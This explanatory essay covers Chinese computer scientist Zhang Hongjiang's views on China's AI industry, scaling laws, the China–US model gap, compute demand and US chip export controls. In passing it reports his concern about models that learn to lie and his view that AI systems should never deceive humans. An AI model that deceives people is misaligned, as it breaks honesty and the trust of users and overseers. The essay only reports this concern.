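# Zhang Hongjiang on China's AI industry, the compute gap and US chip export controls

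## Who Zhang Hongjiang is and where he has spoken

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, former software executive and venture investor. He founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute that builds AI models and hosts a large annual AI conference. Since 2024 he has spoken publicly a few times about how Chinese AI developers compare with American ones, the computing power both need, and how to keep powerful AI systems safe. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so his comments on what Chinese developers lack are relevant to what those restrictions achieve, even when he doesn't mention them.

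### From video search to cloud computing and venture capital

Zhang earned his first degree at Zhengzhou University and, in 1991, a doctorate in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Denmark. He specialised in multimedia computing, working on methods for analysing and searching images and video. He worked at the National University of Singapore and then, from 1995, at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Silicon Valley. Four years later he returned to China to help build up Microsoft's business there, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article by an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. He became assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and later chief technology officer of its research and development group for the region. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him an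 international member in 2022.

In 2011 Zhang left Microsoft to become chief executive of Kingsoft, a Chinese software company, and he founded and ran its offshoot Kingsoft Cloud. A cloud company rents out the capacity of servers in its data centres, so running one means buying chips, securing electricity and estimating years ahead how much computing customers will want. Zhang describes these same problems when he talks about AI. He stepped down at the end of 2016 and the next year joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm that has invested in ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the delivery company Meituan and the carmaker Li Auto.

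SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a biography on the Singapore Conference on AI website dated 4 December 2023, gives the fullest list of his later roles. He was then a venture partner at Source Code Capital, a senior adviser to the American investment firm Carlyle and an independent director of three companies listed in the United States or Hong Kong. Of these roles, only the Source Code Capital post has been confirmed since, in December 2025.

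So he may have a stake in the subject. He knows data centres first-hand, has sat on the board of 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre operator, and works for a firm that profits when Chinese technology companies do well. SCAI's biography does not mention whether he still owns shares in Kingsoft Cloud. These interests don't make him wrong, and they could bias him in different directions. Demand for ever more computing is good for cloud companies, while a fund with money in consumer apps might prefer to hear that apps are where China will win. He has argued against that view of apps in a debate with a ByteDance executive.

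### BAAI and Zhang's place in it

Sources disagree about his title at the institute. SCAI's biography is headed "Chairman", but its text lists him as chairman of BAAI's Academic Advisory Committee, a narrower job. Bit Wise calls him "a founding chairman", and the participant list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, has "Founding Chairman". "Founder" or "founding chairman" is the safest description. Other people run the institute. Huang Tiejun was its dean in 2023, and Wang Zhongyuan was its president by June 2026. Zhang's remarks are therefore not statements of BAAI policy, and they should not be read as the Chinese government's position either.

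BAAI was founded in 2018 and made its name in 2021 with WuDao, a model it presented as the largest in the world. In 2023 it released a third generation to the public, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). That release included Aquila, a Chinese and English language model in two sizes, and FlagEval, a platform for testing models with a bank of 84,433 questions. Huang said at the launch that no single institution or company should monopolize large-model technology. More recently the institute has moved towards finished applications. Zheng Cuiying's report from its June 2026 conference, 郑 (2026), *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, describes four AI agents, including one that helps doctors read heart MRI scans.

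The conference also gives BAAI a part in discussions of AI risk. It is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's most-watched television show, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing opened the 2023 meeting. Its speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* dismisses as silly the assumption foreigners sometimes make that nobody in China talks about such risks.

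Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the same meeting by video. He called for China to help shape safety rules, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Synced mentions a question-and-answer session with Altman but does not name the questioner, so its report is not evidence of Zhang's views.

### Compute, chips and scaling

At the 2024 panel, Zhang described modern AI as a combination of algorithms, computing power and data, and added that algorithms mostly reflect talent. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

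A language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its parameters or "weights". Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in text, cut into short pieces that engineers call tokens; the model predicts each next token; and a program adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction comes out slightly better. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at about six operations per parameter per token:

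$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The larger Aquila has 33 billion parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model of that size on a trillion tokens. The total is about 2 × 10²³ operations. One modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly sixteen years. A thousand of them would need about six days, and the strongest models take far more work than this.

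The thousand chips finish in six days only if they don't sit idle. Each has to fetch numbers from memory quickly, and all of them have to exchange results constantly. An advanced chip therefore needs fast memory and fast connections as well as fast arithmetic. A developer with older chips can use more of them, but this takes more electricity and floor space, and more time is lost to coordination. A shortage of good chips makes training slower and more expensive before it makes training impossible.

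Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests. One answer takes very little computing next to training, but every question requires more. The computing needed for inference has also grown since late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer. Chinese uses the same word, 推理, for both "reasoning" and "inference", so the 推理 scaling law that Chinese reports of Zhang's 2025 speech attribute to him could mean either. The context there is reasoning models, though the two senses overlap in practice because a reasoning model does its extra work during inference.

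A scaling law is the observed regularity that models improve predictably as their size, data and compute grow. In its simplest form the model's prediction error *L* falls as a power of compute:

$$L \approx aC^{-b}$$

with *a* and *b* measured by experiment. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent takes another tenfold increase. Steady progress thus needs budgets that multiply. Nothing in the formula guarantees that lower prediction error will bring any particular skill, and researchers argue about how far the curve goes. Zhang uses the term more broadly, to mean that a larger model will be a more capable one. He told the panel that this belief explains the whole scramble for resources: developers who hold it want more chips, then data centres to put them in, then power to run them.

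Export controls act on the first link of that chain. They are US rules that forbid, or require a licence for, selling certain advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. They limit what Chinese companies can buy in future, but they cannot remove chips already in Chinese data centres or knowledge of methods already published. Their advocates hope to preserve or widen the compute gap, the difference in AI computing capacity available to American and Chinese developers. The gap matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

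Zhang follows common usage in calling a model "open-source" if anyone may download its weights. The term slightly overstates how open these models are, since the developer often keeps the training data and some of the code private. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, inspect it and alter it without paying for the original training run, though they still need compute for inference.

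### Four occasions

Zhang made the earliest and best documented of his main statements on a panel in Beijing in late March 2024. The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit that runs a popular science channel on WeChat, organised the discussion, which lasted nearly two hours. The other panellists were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar who advises the government, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Zhou Zhonghe, an evolutionary biologist and the channel's editor-in-chief, moderated. Zhang spoke in Chinese about China's own weaknesses to an informed domestic audience, whose questioners included an employee of the AI company Zhipu and a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. According to Bit Wise, the panellists had all attended the second International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing that month, where they helped to draft a statement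 on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do.

ChinaTalk published Bit Wise's highlights and a long translation on 10 May 2024. Much of the translation was done by machine and "manually checked for obvious errors only". The AI researcher Yann LeCun appears as "Yang Likun", his Chinese name in Roman letters, and Zhang says that an investment figure is "not a slap on the head", a literal rendering of a Chinese idiom for a number made up on the spot. The argument is still easy to follow, and the long disagreement between Zhang and Li makes both positions clearer, but the translation is not reliable enough to build much on a single "must" or "may". Bit Wise also summarises what the panellists believed as a group, sometimes based on the words of someone other than Zhang.

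Three months after the panel, Zhang gave an interview to the Financial Times, an international business newspaper. *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024), dated 27 June, has a headline that quotes him: "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". In the line beneath, the newspaper calls him one of China's leading advocates for AI safeguards and says that international collaboration is key. The quotation is good evidence of what he wants, though newspapers do shorten quotations to fit a headline. Neither the headline nor the line beneath it mentions chips.

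On 11 September 2025 he spoke at the opening of the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai, an annual financial technology event. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025) reports 550 guests from 16 countries and regions. Zhang appeared as an investor and spoke about the growth of the AI industry, on a programme with the founder of Alibaba Cloud and the chief executive of the payments company Ant Group. The record of his speech consists of brief press reports. 环球网's *从前沿想象到AI落地,创新如何重塑增长* (2025), from the Chinese-language website of the Global Times newspaper, has three sentences on him. Li Wenyao's report for the same site, 李 (2025), *2025外滩大会*, adds the American building projects he listed and a figure for US companies' capital spending. Both paraphrase him. The two reports agree, but they come from one newsroom, so this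 is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate outlets.

The fourth statement is a conversation with Jany Hejuan Zhao, the founder of the business news company NextFin.AI, at the T-EDGE technology conference in December 2025. *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (zhangxinyue, 2025), published on 19 December, reports the conversation and introduces him as a venture partner at Source Code Capital. It covers more topics than the Shanghai reports, including computing power, China's position and the danger of models that learn to lie, and quotes him directly on several of them. However, it paraphrases some of his most interesting remarks and gets at least one technical detail wrong. It says Zhang equated one megawatt of electricity with 500,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. A data-centre GPU uses about one or two kilowatts, including its share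 of cooling and networking, so a megawatt can run several hundred GPUs, perhaps a thousand. Half a million would need between 500 and 1,000 megawatts. Zhang is a former cloud executive and is unlikely to believe the published figure, so either he or someone involved in reporting the conversation mistakenly substituted "megawatt" for "gigawatt".

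## Can China catch up through applications, or must it build the strongest models?

At the March 2024 panel, the moderator, Zhou Zhonghe, asked about China's strengths and weaknesses in AI. Li Hang of ByteDance was hopeful because Chinese companies had done very well in the internet and mobile internet eras by building applications, and he expected AI to offer them similar chances. He said many practical uses didn't need a model as large as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and he saw openings in office assistants, robots, scientific research and entertainment. But he also said, in Bit Wise's translation, that OpenAI was a step ahead, and that Chinese companies knew the published science of large models but had not fully mastered the engineering.

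Zhang thought the comparison with the internet might fail. He said AI products used to do one thing each, but developers are now aiming at AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). A general model gains functions with every release, and some companies go bankrupt each time OpenAI adds one. Runway, an American company that sells video-generation tools, became nervous when OpenAI demonstrated its own video generator, Sora. This reminded Zhang of how software companies feared Microsoft's operating system in the 1990s, but he thought antitrust law would not help against a model that was simply so strong. Using hypothetical scores, he said a company with a 70-point specialised model will always be afraid of a 90-point general model that covers its speciality and everything else.

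Li answered that smaller search engines still had opportunities despite Google. Zhang replied that Google had 90 per cent of the market, while Microsoft had 3 per cent after more than twenty years of hard work. Li said that if GPT-4 and a small model both scored 90 on some job, the small one might be the better buy. Zhang said that ChatGPT had already killed all kinds of translation software. Li had heard of American companies that found GPT-4 very expensive to adapt to their own fields. Zhang replied that this meant GPT-4 hadn't reached 90 points yet. Li conceded that users who depend on a leading general model are hard to win away, but he still didn't believe that one big model could do everything.

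Zhang's last answer is a little too convenient, because it lets him treat any specialised product that survives as proof only that general models haven't reached 90 points. The Google figures don't quite fit his argument either. Google's search engine is itself a specialised product, so its 90 per cent is evidence that a leader is hard to dislodge, which Li granted, and not that general products absorb specialised ones. Sora is a weak example for the same reason. Zhang called it part of a large multimodal model, but OpenAI had built it to make video.

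Apple's Newton, an early handheld computer, failed because its handwriting and speech recognition weren't good enough. Zhang drew the lesson, in an aside, that a product which delivers 60 per cent when users expect 90 is worth nothing. By that reasoning, a small model's lower price matters only for jobs it can do well enough, and for those jobs Li is right. The dispute therefore depends on how many valuable jobs only a frontier model can do, which changes as both kinds of model improve.

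Zhang warned against assuming that success in applications would repeat itself, but he did not say outright that China must build the strongest models. That would follow only if Chinese products will have to compete with American general models. Within China, a Chinese general model could absorb those products just as well as an American one.

### What happened to the specialists

Runway survived competition from Sora. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) still listed Runway's Gen-4 among the leading Western video tools in June 2026, though this comparison of Chinese and American models relies mainly on adoption and user reports. Zhang named no translation software company and gave no figures, and saying that such software "died" was probably an exaggeration.

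Li's own employer, ByteDance, has done well in video generation. He told the panel that its PixelDance had beaten Runway, but Sora then beat PixelDance. ByteDance's later generator, Seedance, became popular in China for making microdramas (short serials for smartphones), according to *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an Into Asia podcast interview from April 2026. Osawa, Liu and Yang wrote in *ByteDance’s Upcoming ‘World Model’* that Chinese developers had already pulled ahead in video. Huxiu puts them close behind, with weaknesses in long professional videos, built-in sound and consistency from shot to shot.

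Small models have done well too. Li was right about their cost, but many of the successful ones are general models, as Zhang argued, rather than the customised ones Li described. Huxiu ranks Chinese models with fewer than 40 billion parameters among the best in the world. Some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models run at a usable speed on a home computer with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is about 75 per cent accurate at extracting information from documents, a task on which Chinese models are close to OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

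Programming offers the best evidence for Zhang Hongjiang's view. Zhang Chi, the guest on the Into Asia podcast, worked on mathematics and coding at Seed, ByteDance's AI division, from 2025 to 2026 and then became an assistant professor at Peking University. He finds American programming agents so useful that he has wondered whether to take on doctoral students at all. One of these agents, Claude Code, combines a general model from the American developer Anthropic with a "harness", the software through which the model reads files and runs commands. After the harness's source code leaked, one of his colleagues easily modified it so that it can call a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek instead, but Zhang Chi doesn't think the result is really useful compared with the original.

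### Scaling and the paths not taken

Zhang's prediction depends on general models continuing to improve, and for that he relies on the scaling law. Zhou raised the doubts of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, who held that training on large amounts of text could not by itself produce human-level intelligence. Zhou added that others thought the method was already near its limit. Zhang said he might offend someone, then called people who expect limits soon "not real practitioners". He recommended the views of Yang Zhilin, the head of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Zhang thought the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most large models now use, was still far from its limit, though developers might be short of data.

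When an audience member asked about Sam Altman's reported plan to spend $7 trillion on semiconductors, Zhang called the figure a reasonable prediction and said that scaling current models up 1,000 times might require it. If he meant 1,000 times the compute, prediction error would fall by about 29 per cent, using the earlier example exponent of 0.05. The investment makes sense only if that modest fall in error brings a large gain in ability.

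The appeal to practitioners is weak. LeCun himself worked at a company that trains large models, and researchers who doubt a method seldom spend their careers on it, so those who do can be expected to agree. LeCun's more specific complaint, which he had made to Li in person, was that current models lack a "world model", an internal representation of how things behave and change. Zhang thought Sora had begun to learn one, since nobody had told it that a jeep follows the road. He quoted Richard Feynman's remark that he could not understand what he could not create, and concluded that a system which can create something must understand it, but this is the converse of Feynman's remark and doesn't follow from it.

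Xue Lan, the policy scholar on the panel, asked whether everyone's commitment to the Transformer might be hiding a better path. This is path dependence, in which money and talent flow to the leading design and keep it ahead. He said electric cars competed with petrol cars a century ago and lost, but are now doing very well. Zhang answered that after alternating current won, direct current was used only for batteries. This was an odd example, since Zhang has run data centres, where every chip uses direct current. Li gave a better reply, saying that researchers keep looking for alternatives and some look good when small, but none had beaten the Transformer once scaled up.

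The question matters more for a country with less compute, because a different path might need less of it. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview in which Zhu, who runs his own AI institute in Beijing, urged China to explore several paths at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data". But Zhang Chi, a former doctoral student of Zhu's who later worked at the institute, says its teams gradually moved to Transformers for almost everything. He still doubts that scaling is all there is to intelligence, but he calls it the only method that works across the field.

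Progress since the panel supports Zhang against anyone who expected an early limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning. These gains are less clearly evidence for scaling alone, because reasoning models brought a new training method as well as more compute. It is still unclear whether LeCun is right about text.

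Zhang's own view has shifted somewhat. In the December 2025 conversation that zhangxinyue reported, he said that scaling had become less efficient than it was three to five years earlier but was "far from reaching its limit", and that for reasoning models it had only just begun. He no longer treated the Transformer as the only workable design, and he called research on world models promising, naming LeCun as one of its leaders.

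### Papers, talent and paying customers

Of the three ingredients he listed at the panel, Zhang worried least about data, because he thought China could make up for any shortage in many ways. On talent, he said that Stanford's annual AI Index ranks MIT tenth among institutions for AI papers, behind nine Chinese institutions. He took this as proof that China has plenty of talent, but thought its researchers now had to turn quantity into quality and make breakthroughs instead of following others.

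He did not say which edition he meant. The 2026 edition supports the national pattern, though not the detail about MIT. *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), Fudan University's summary of that edition, reports that China leads the world in both AI papers and citations. Paper counts favour large institutions, give a routine paper the same weight as the one that introduced the Transformer, and omit work that companies don't publish. That omission is serious because companies produced over 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025.

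The hundred most-cited AI papers are a better guide to breakthroughs. Between 2021 and 2024 the number from the US fell from 64 to 46 and the number from China rose from 33 to 41, so China has made much of the shift that Zhang wanted. It still released fewer notable models than the US in 2025, 30 against 50. By the end of that year Zhang's main complaint was about organisation rather than papers. He told Zhao that Chinese teams were good at individual innovations but weaker at combining them into whole systems. Xue had made a similar point at the panel, saying that China most lacked an ecosystem connecting companies, universities and research institutes.

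Zhang also complained that many Chinese companies make little use of productivity tools and rely on extra staff, which keeps output per person low. He had envied the foreign market for business software since returning to China twenty-five years earlier. He therefore thought it reasonable for Chinese software firms to sell abroad, where businesses are more willing to pay. Weak demand at home is a problem for Li's route, because an application strategy needs paying customers.

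Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Beijing AI company 01.AI, has since made a similar case to Li's in an interview with the Financial Times. He said American giants are betting that the winner takes all, while Chinese developers with fewer resources have found an efficient route by concentrating on applications. He also said the competition is moving to factories and core business operations. His company sells help with such uses of AI. Some of China's best developers still have little revenue. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, took in $105 million in 2025, though its sales have doubled every year since 2022.

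### How far behind are Chinese models?

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends a great deal on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI found that they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in an April 2026 evaluation (CAISI, 2026). It then judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which put it six months behind.

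The gap looks small in percentage terms. The Stanford index puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent by October.

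These percentages are hard to interpret. Arena uses a rating scale like that of chess, on which the chance that users prefer the stronger model depends on the difference in ratings, Δ:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The leading models score around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7 per cent is roughly 40 points, and users prefer the stronger model about 56 per cent of the time. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage gap by two-fifths without any change in the models. Measuring the lag in months is difficult too. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, releases come in jumps, so the lag depends on whether one matches a Chinese model with the American one just above it or just below.

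The choice of test matters even more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has these scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults, public) | 75.3 | 81.0 |
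| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 41.7 | 78.0 |

Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but cannot easily do so for a private one. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the contest, but it first checked its test set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise found Moonshot's July model significantly below the newest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks.

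Zhang Chi, who saw the tuning from inside Seed, says team leaders there concentrated on the benchmarks they were responsible for, and that results affected how the company evaluated its staff. In December 2024 Seed believed "by their own standard" that it had caught up with GPT-4o, until DeepSeek's new models showed otherwise. On paper, every big Chinese technology company has a model close to the American frontier, but Zhang Chi finds these models not useful at all for his own work and believes the gap is growing.

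His main explanation is a feedback loop in which people give American models their important work and developers use what they learn to improve the models. Chinese models started out weaker, so they get less of this feedback. He also cites poor data and slow iteration, which he attributes partly to chips. He suspects many companies save time through distillation, training their models on answers copied from a stronger one. He repeats a rumour that Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance probably needed six.

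This is one man's testimony, based on a year spent mostly on a mathematics team that he describes as more or less a side project, and he gave it before GLM-5.2 came out. He expected the leaders of companies such as Zhipu to disagree, although Zhipu's Tang Jie had said in January that the gap might not have narrowed, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. The measured lag in months has not clearly grown, but a constant lag means a larger gap in ability when the leading models improve faster. If they gain 14 index points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points, and at half that rate it is about 4. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers are prominent, were only four months behind closed ones in early 2026 but still 8 points short.

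For daily use, Huxiu's breakdown is more helpful than any single number. Huxiu estimates that Chinese models have caught up or nearly caught up in ordinary Chinese conversation and document work, are one to two years from catching up on long programming tasks, and are two to four years from steady adoption by businesses worldwide. Li's customers mostly fall in the first group. Zhang Chi cares about work in the second, where a cheap model that loses track halfway through falls short of the pass mark.

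Forecasts from late November 2026 disagree. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers and sees that larger number as China's advantage. That advantage would matter little in a market that splits 90 to 3. Zhang now seems less sure that AI will be such a market. When asked about Google and OpenAI in December 2025, he said that several ecosystems might thrive together, as they do on smartphones.

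## Computing power and the US chip controls

Zhang has spoken more firmly over time about China's need for computing power. When he went through the three ingredients of AI at the March 2024 panel, he passed quickly over data, said "the next step is just talent", and moved on to applications without giving an opinion on hardware.

Bit Wise concluded that the panellists "did not believe compute to be the major bottleneck" and that talent worried them more. The only supporting remark it quoted came from Li Hang, who called the shortage of computing power "a relatively short-term problem". Zhang never said this, and it was Li who answered when an audience member, citing the US ban on high-end AI chips, asked which of the three ingredients China should put first. Xue Lan answered the follow-up question of whether the state could pool the country's Nvidia chips for a national effort. He thought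 that might have worked a few decades ago, under the planned economy. Zhang rejoined the conversation only when Zhou turned it back to talent.

His silence might mean that he preferred not to discuss American policy in public. It might also mean that he saw no hardware problem, but that is hard to square with his account of the scramble for chips and power, or with his defence of Altman's $7 trillion plan, to which he added that other businesses might need similar sums. It would be odd to believe all this and also think that losing access to the best chips hardly matters. Bit Wise's conclusion, which fits Li well, is therefore a poor fit for Zhang.

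### Why cheaper models might need more chips

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could build strong models cheaply, and American technology shares fell sharply on the 27th. Many investors thought developers would now need fewer chips. Zhang argued the opposite in his Shanghai speech that September. According to one news report, he said that DeepSeek's low costs raise total demand for computing power, and that China must expand its chips and data centres quickly, given the pace of American building. He stressed large single sites, citing the 200,000-processor cluster run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The phrase "large gap" appears in the report's headline but may not be Zhang's.

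According to 李, Zhang also said that the main American technology companies would spend over $300 billion on AI in 2025, which was close to other estimates. Jiang (2025), in *算力竞赛加剧？*, put the planned spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta at more than $320 billion, up from $246 billion in 2024. Jiang also quotes Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, who had made the same argument seven months before Zhang. Midha said that companies keep buying chips even when their computing becomes ten times as productive, because they find more uses for them.

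Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. It holds only if use grows fast enough. Suppose that each request takes an amount of computing *c*, that the price follows the cost, and that the number of requests *Q* rises as the price falls. Total computing *T* is then

$$T = cQ, \qquad Q \propto c^{-e}, \qquad \text{so} \quad T \propto c^{1-e}$$

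where *e* measures how strongly use responds to price. Let developers cut *c* to a tenth. If *e* is 1.3, people make twenty times as many requests and total computing doubles. If *e* is 0.7, they make five times as many and total computing halves. Zhang's conclusion therefore needs *e* to be above 1. The numbers here are only an illustration, and he is not known to have made any such calculation.

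American spending has kept growing. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts the four largest US cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 at close to $700 billion, about three quarters of it for AI computing. That fits Zhang's prediction but doesn't show that *e* is above 1, because models have also become more capable, which would have raised demand even at the old price. Zhang himself mentioned another cause, which is that models now process longer documents and retain more of their earlier work, so each request can take more computing.

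Efficiency still helps a country that is short of chips. If each request needs a tenth of the computing power, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can serve ten times as many requests. But if *e* is 1.3, its customers would want to make twenty times as many, so its shortage would get worse.

Zhang's emphasis on large single sites makes most sense for training, when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Inference is easier to spread out, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Distance may be becoming less of an obstacle for other work too. In *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*, Yang (2026) reports that Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, which sells computing capacity, said fast private networks let a model developer rent chips from several companies and use two sites together. Fang wants customers to decide how to combine the capacity, so this is still quite different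 from the national effort that Xue had doubted.

In December 2025 Jany Hejuan Zhao suggested to Zhang that the industry now worried more about electricity than chips. In zhangxinyue's paraphrase, he answered that computing power remained the ultimate bottleneck, though energy and grid capacity had become critical too. He thought the US had plenty of energy but a limited grid and slow construction, problems that American innovation and capital would probably fix. He also cited DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, which says more GPUs would make the model considerably better. He wanted China to build whole systems combining chips, computing clusters and power supply. Calling computing power the ultimate bottleneck is much stronger than anything he said about hardware in 2024, although at the panel he was discussing what China lacked, while here he was mainly comparing chips with electricity.

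### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 to fall just below the limit. The Commerce Department tightened the limits a year after the ban, and Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20.

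In December 2024 the US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also added more chipmaking equipment and software tools that year, according to Fudan University, which describes the US as looking for control points at every stage of building a country's AI capability. China's own chipmakers need these inputs, so the controls now restrict what China can make as well as what it can buy.

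The US both tightened and loosened its chip controls in 2025. News agencies reported in March that the Commerce Department had added BAAI, the institute Zhang founded, to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to organisations on the list. In April the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for lost sales, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia said in July that it would get the licences, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person. On 8 December the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. The conference where Zhang spoke to Zhao opened that day, but zhangxinyue's report of their conversation doesn't mention the decision.

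Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

Zhang is not known to have given a direct verdict on any of these rules. The closest source is Eulerpool's *Zhang Hongjiang* (2024), a second-hand summary of his June 2024 interview with the Financial Times. According to it, he discussed how the controls affect the long-term development of Chinese AI and how much modern models depend on computing power. He also saw strengths in China's young entrepreneurs and in its data for uses such as smart cities and robotics. The summary doesn't record whether he thought the controls were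 working or wanted them lifted.

Zhang's belief in scaling doesn't settle it either, because the controls depend on the same belief. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are aimed at advanced AI, which needs rapidly growing amounts of computing, and that semiconductors are only the means. It says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4 and that training a model could take millions by 2030. If scaling stopped working, a shortage of chips would matter much less.

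### How large is the compute gap?

Estimates of the American lead run from about threefold to a hundredfold, mostly because people are measuring different things.

The lowest estimates of the compute gap compare single chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Nvidia's B200 was about three times as fast as Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at 16-bit arithmetic. The gap had been tenfold in 2018. Five months later, McGuire put the gap at about fivefold and expected it to reach seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. He used the two companies' published plans and compared the chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation.

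McGuire also noticed that Huawei's 2026 chips would score lower than the 910C, which looks right so far. In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a machine with 1,024 of its new Ascend 950 chips, which together perform 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second, according to Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. That works out at a score of about 7,800 per chip, compared with 12,000 for the 910C. The score may understate the new chip's usefulness, since developers increasingly use 8-bit and even 4-bit arithmetic.

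The gap in production is far larger. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, against 4.5 million for Nvidia. Huawei would then make 18 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but they are so much weaker that their combined computing power would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's. He expected this to fall to 2 per cent by 2027, even if Huawei made four million chips that year.

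This calculation compares two manufacturers, but Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, five times Huawei's reported production, though most were weakened versions. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of better ones. McGuire also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors and, on the American side, the chips that Google designs for itself. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a fair guide to how little computing power China would have if it had to depend on Huawei, but it doesn't reliably indicate what Chinese developers have now.

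Two people in the industry have given rounder figures, without explaining how they reached them. Geopolitechs (2024) reported that Xu Bing, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, put the gap at roughly tenfold in May 2024. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's.

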